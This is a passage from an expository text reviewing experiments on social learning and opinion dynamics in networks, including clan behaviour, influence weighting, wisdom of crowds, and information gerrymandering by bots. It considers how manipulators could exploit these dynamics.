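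Players could pass on only a colour, not a probability, so a player who averages adopts the majority colour among their contacts' latest guesses and their own. A Bayesian player infers what each contact saw and which guesses merely repeat earlier ones. The researchers chose three networks on which the two kinds of player would often behave differently.

Majority followers and Bayesian players differ most clearly in cohesive groups. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group a clan if each member has at least as many contacts inside it as outside. Once a clan of majority followers agrees, outsiders cannot change the members' minds, even if the members are wrong. Bayesian players can sometimes tell that they are wrong and switch.

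If all players were Bayesian and knew this about each other, every percentage in this table would be zero:

| What players did | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan kept a wrong guess that Bayesian players would have dropped | 95% of 74 cases | 30% of 33 cases |
| A player who had enough information to know what most of the hints said still switched to follow the contacts' majority | 95% of 73 cases | 60% of 35 cases |
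| A player failed to copy a contact who saw everything the player saw, and more | 83% of 140 cases | 55% of 112 cases |

The last row needs a small correction. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, proved that copying a better-informed contact is the best choice only if that contact is also better informed than everyone else the player hears, a condition the original paper omitted. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks and does not change the experimental results.

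Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian, though both figures are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. They suspect that education explains the gap, but the two groups also differed in country, age and surroundings, so the experiment can't show what caused it.

The first row matters most for manipulation. The villagers' clans held on to a shared guess almost as firmly as majority rule predicts, and this behaviour would stop a bot from changing a clan's opinion. But none of the players was a bot, and everybody knew that all the hints were equally reliable. People may behave differently if they admire an outsider or suspect that the outsider is lying.

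### Being heard and listening

When people can pass on numbers, experimenters can estimate the influence vector directly by checking how much each person's initial information counts in the group's later estimates. Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, did this and found that people gain influence by listening to many others as well as by being heard by many. They proposed that a person weighs each contact in proportion to

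$$d_j^{\,\rho},$$

where $d_j$ is the number of people that contact $j$ listens to. At $\rho = 0$ this is averaging with equal weights, and at $\rho = 1$ a contact who listens to twice as many people gets twice the weight.

Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, reran the same four-person network with 76 students in Valencia. Each group exchanged estimates of an unknown number for 16 rounds, and then did so again with three new numbers. The results differ sharply:

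| Agent | Others who hear it | Others it hears | Influence under averaging | Corazzini and colleagues | Brandts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 42% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 32% | 31% | 29% |

In Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, agent 4 has slightly more influence than agent 1, although only agent 1 hears agent 4. Averaging explains part of agent 4's influence, because everybody hears agent 1.

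Brandts and colleagues had also tested 144 students in Barcelona on two other networks. On a ring, the four initial estimates had roughly equal influence, as averaging predicts. On an uneven network, averaging predicted influences of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and the measured influences were 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. The match is close even though the averaging rule leaves out everything people might work out about each other.

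In the uneven networks in these studies, members differ both in how many people they listen to and in how many listen to them. Battiston and Stanca (2015), in *Boundedly Rational Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, separated the two effects with 96 students in Milan, again in groups of four. Two people in their network each had two listeners, but one listened to two people and the other to only one. If everyone averaged the opinions they heard, both would have 32% of the influence. In the experiment, the one who listened to two people had 29% and the other had 22%, a statistically significant difference.

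Listening seems to help a little, but far less than being heard. The gap between Battiston and Stanca's two agents was 7 percentage points, compared with 43 points between agents 1 and 2 in Brandts and colleagues' experiment. Battiston and Stanca's students also came closer to giving everyone equal influence than to plain averaging, perhaps partly because their instructions told them to average all the initial numbers they knew or could infer.

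Manipulators could exploit even a small reward for listening. In the averaging models, a manipulator that listens loses influence because its own belief moves. But an account can appear to follow thousands of people and ignore them all. If someone uses Corazzini and colleagues' rule with $\rho = 1$ to divide trust between a friend who listens to five people and a bot that appears to listen to fifty, the bot gets ten elevenths of that trust. The experiments didn't test faked listening, because players could see the true network.

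They also provide little evidence about the long run. In Brandts and colleagues' study, estimates within a group moved closer together, but no group ended with four identical estimates. If a source's influence takes 69 rounds to reach half its full effect, a 16-round session will show only about 15% of the full effect, and the rest has to be inferred from the model.

### When more contacts teach people less

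People, like averaging agents, tend to count the same information again when it reaches them by a new route. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which people treated related reports as independent, including one that used a simple computer task where the overlap was obvious. In its own experiment, people guessed one after another and saw some of the earlier guesses. Seeing additional guesses improved accuracy when those guesses didn't share a common origin.

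That condition often fails in dense networks, because most early guesses there draw on the same few predecessors. In the experiment, seeing others' guesses improved people's accuracy twice as much on sparse networks as on dense ones. If five friends repeat one bot's claim, someone who overlooks the shared source counts it as five pieces of evidence.

*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* points out that when agents instead talk repeatedly and average the opinions they hear, the density of a large network does not affect whether they learn the truth.

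### Crowds with and without a centre

In real groups, some people have far more listeners than others. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, before and after seeing their contacts' answers. Groups became more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones. In a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), Centola calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds.

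The harm done by a centre fits Golub and Jackson's condition that nobody may keep a large influence weight. The improvement without a centre is harder to explain. If everyone has the same number of contacts, contacts listen to each other, and all weights are equal, a round of averaging does not change the group's mean estimate. The mean can improve only if some people give others more weight than they get back and those who keep their views tend to be right.

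Suppose a meal has 500 calories, and two people guess 500 and 900, for a mean of 700. If the accurate person gives the other's guess a weight of 0.1 and the inaccurate person gives the accurate one's a weight of 0.5, the accurate person has five sixths of the influence and they settle at about 567. A crowd can therefore settle on a more accurate estimate than the mean of its initial guesses when its knowledgeable members revise their guesses less.

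Becker and colleagues' participants all had reason to be accurate, so holding firm could be a useful sign of knowledge. But a manipulator who never changes position looks the same as someone who knows the answer. In a network with such a fixed source, holding firm gives influence to whoever is most stubborn, right or wrong.

Centralization isn't always harmful, even among honest people. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups, who worked on 54 estimation tasks. They model a group's estimate as

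$$\omega\,a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar a,$$

where $a_1$ is the central person's initial estimate, $\bar a$ is the mean of all initial estimates, and $\omega$ is the degree of centralization.

Having a central member helps a group when a few people make enormous errors. Suppose the true answer is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,000, so the mean is 190. If $\omega$ is one third and the central member is chosen at random, the group's estimate is 160 nine times out of ten, when the central member guessed 100, and 460 one time in ten. The centralized group is therefore usually closer to the truth than the mean is, although its estimate still averages 190 across all choices of central member.

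In the data, which structure did better depended on how heavy-tailed the initial guesses were. Groups made smaller errors under decentralized influence when a bell curve fitted the guesses best, but centralized influence was better for most tasks, where a skewed distribution with a long right tail fitted better. This finding weakens any general rule that a group without a centre is wiser.

Almaatouq and colleagues, however, rely on a debatable premise. They count a group's estimates before discussion as fully decentralized and assume that discussion can only centralize influence, because some members are more talkative or persuasive. Under this assumption, even Becker and colleagues' decentralized groups become slightly centralized once they start talking.

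For manipulation, the more important assumption is that the person at the centre is a random member of the crowd. The centre that protects a crowd from its own wild guesses is also the best position for a deliberate liar. A manipulator seeks out the centre and can state any number. With $\omega$ at one third, each 300 the manipulator adds to its own estimate adds at least 100 to the group's. The extreme guess is then at the centre every time, instead of one time in ten.

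### Information gerrymandering

Estimation games reward accuracy, so they can't show what happens when people also want their own side to win. For *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,520 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a four-minute voting game. Each game split 24 players into two parties of 12. Players could change their voting intention at any time while watching a poll of a few other players. If a party finished with more than 60% of the votes, each of its members earned 2 and each opponent 0.5. If neither party did, nobody earned anything.

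Players wanted to win but preferred losing to deadlock. When every poll contained three members of each party, 55% of games ended with a winner, and neither party had an advantage.

The researchers then changed only who saw whom. Each player still saw six others and six others still saw each player, so everyone had the same amount of influence. What changed was how well each party spent it. Here is one arrangement that matches the imbalance they report:

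- All 12 yellow players see four yellow and two purple players.
- Six purple players also see four yellow and two purple players.
- The other six purple players see only purple players.

Yellow now leads in 18 of the 24 polls. Half of purple's influence goes to six people who would vote purple anyway. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts so that the other party wastes its votes.

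They measure it by the influence gap, which is one party's average influence assortment minus the other's. A player's influence assortment is the majority party's fraction of that player's poll, positive if the majority is the player's own party and negative if it is the other. Evenly split polls score zero in the baseline games. In the arrangement above, every yellow player scores 0.67. Six purple players score −0.67 and six score 1, for an average of 0.17, so the gap is 0.5 in yellow's favour.

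With a gap of that size, the favoured party won an average of 57% of the votes, and up to 67% in single games. It also reached the 60% threshold, which determines who gets paid, more often than its opponent. Both effects were statistically significant.

Bots could produce a gap as well. Stewart and colleagues put six bots that always voted for the same party in strategic places, where they made up a quarter of the group:

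| Network | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | no favoured party | 55% |
| Links favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Links isolate both parties equally | no favoured party | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | no favoured party | 0% |

If the players had simply averaged the opinions they saw, fixed sources on only one side would eventually have brought everyone over. In the experiment, these sources gained their party three percentage points, and the increase in its number of wins was not statistically significant. The players' payoffs gave them a permanent reason to favour their own party, which works much like attachment, and they had only four minutes.

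The bots were much better at preventing a decision. The share of games with a winner fell from 55% to 18%, and with bots on both sides every game ended in deadlock. It is therefore easier for a manipulator to stop a group from agreeing than to make it agree on something in particular.

A party that is losing to gerrymandering can protect its members from the other party's influence by surrounding them with one another. If both parties isolate themselves this way, neither has an advantage, but the fraction of games with a winner falls to 15%. Averaged over both parties, a player's expected payoff drops from about 0.69 to 0.19.

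Stewart and colleagues also simulated larger networks in which a few people had very many contacts, and found that gerrymandering could let a party win a majority of votes against one twice its size. The simulated players followed a rule fitted to the experiment, in which the probability of voting for one's own party depended on the poll and the time left. Committed voters in an actual election may not respond to polls in the same way, because the parties in the game were colours that players had belonged to for only a few minutes, and switching did not put friendships at risk.

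### Influence gaps in politics

Stewart and colleagues also looked for influence gaps outside the laboratory. They built networks of legislators from records of who co-sponsored whose bills. In six of eight chambers in the Czech Republic, France, Italy and Romania, influence assortment differed significantly between the governing parties and the rest. In the US Congress, Republicans were less assorted than Democrats until the mid-1990s, when Republican assortment rose to nearly the same level.

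Online, the gap favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and in Twitter mentions in 2010, but it favoured Democrats in a 2016 network of news consumption. These gaps were about as large as those that produced vote skews of more than 10% in the model and the experiment.

The measurements of real networks give the size of the gap but not its effect on votes. In the experiments, players were assigned to places at random, so a difference in votes had to come from the network. But legislators choose their co-sponsors, and people choose which blogs to link to, so a link may reflect similarity rather than influence. Two senators who already agree will sponsor the same bills even if neither has persuaded the other, and the data will show a strong link between them. To tell similarity from influence, one would need to see whether views change after a link appears, or to have links that people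 didn't choose.

These networks also lack influence weights. Co-sponsoring a bill and mentioning an opponent on Twitter each count as exposure, although people often mention opponents to mock them. A large influence gap is therefore a reason to look for manipulation or wasted influence, but it is a poor estimate of how many votes changed as a result.

### Where a falsehood could lodge in a village

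Chandrasekhar and colleagues examined a different kind of real network, the links through which households in 75 Indian villages pass on information. They wanted to know whether these networks contain the clans in which their players had got stuck. A network has no clans if the second-smallest eigenvalue of its normalised Laplacian matrix, a measure of how well every group connects to the rest, is above about 0.71, but it was no higher than 0.4 in any village. A lower value doesn't prove that a village has clans, so the researchers also simulated majority rule on each network, giving every household an initial hint that had a 60% chance of being right.

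On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45% did. Households got stuck more often in villages whose groups had weaker links to the rest of the village. For example, if hints are right 60% of the time, three mutual friends all start out wrong 6.4% of the time, and if each has no more than two other contacts, they then stay wrong forever.

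These are real links but simulated beliefs. Households in the simulation weigh all their contacts equally and never look for new evidence, and the simulation contains no manipulator. It is still possible to work out what one could do. Suppose each of the three friends also hears two bots that always give the wrong answer:

- If all three friends start out right, each counts three right answers against two wrong ones, and the bots never succeed.
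- If just one friend starts out wrong, the other two each count two right answers against three wrong ones and switch.

The bots reduce how often the friends end up right from 65% to 22%, and the friends who are wrong stay wrong even after the bots disappear.

A clan's protection therefore depends on when the manipulator arrives. The same accounts that would fail after the friends have agreed on the truth can succeed while the question is new, and the manipulator can then leave. This is a reason to get accurate information to close-knit groups early. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend that policymakers also create occasions for people from different groups to talk, such as village meetings. These would loosen the clans in which mistakes persist, but under majority rule they would also make it easier for later falsehoods to enter.
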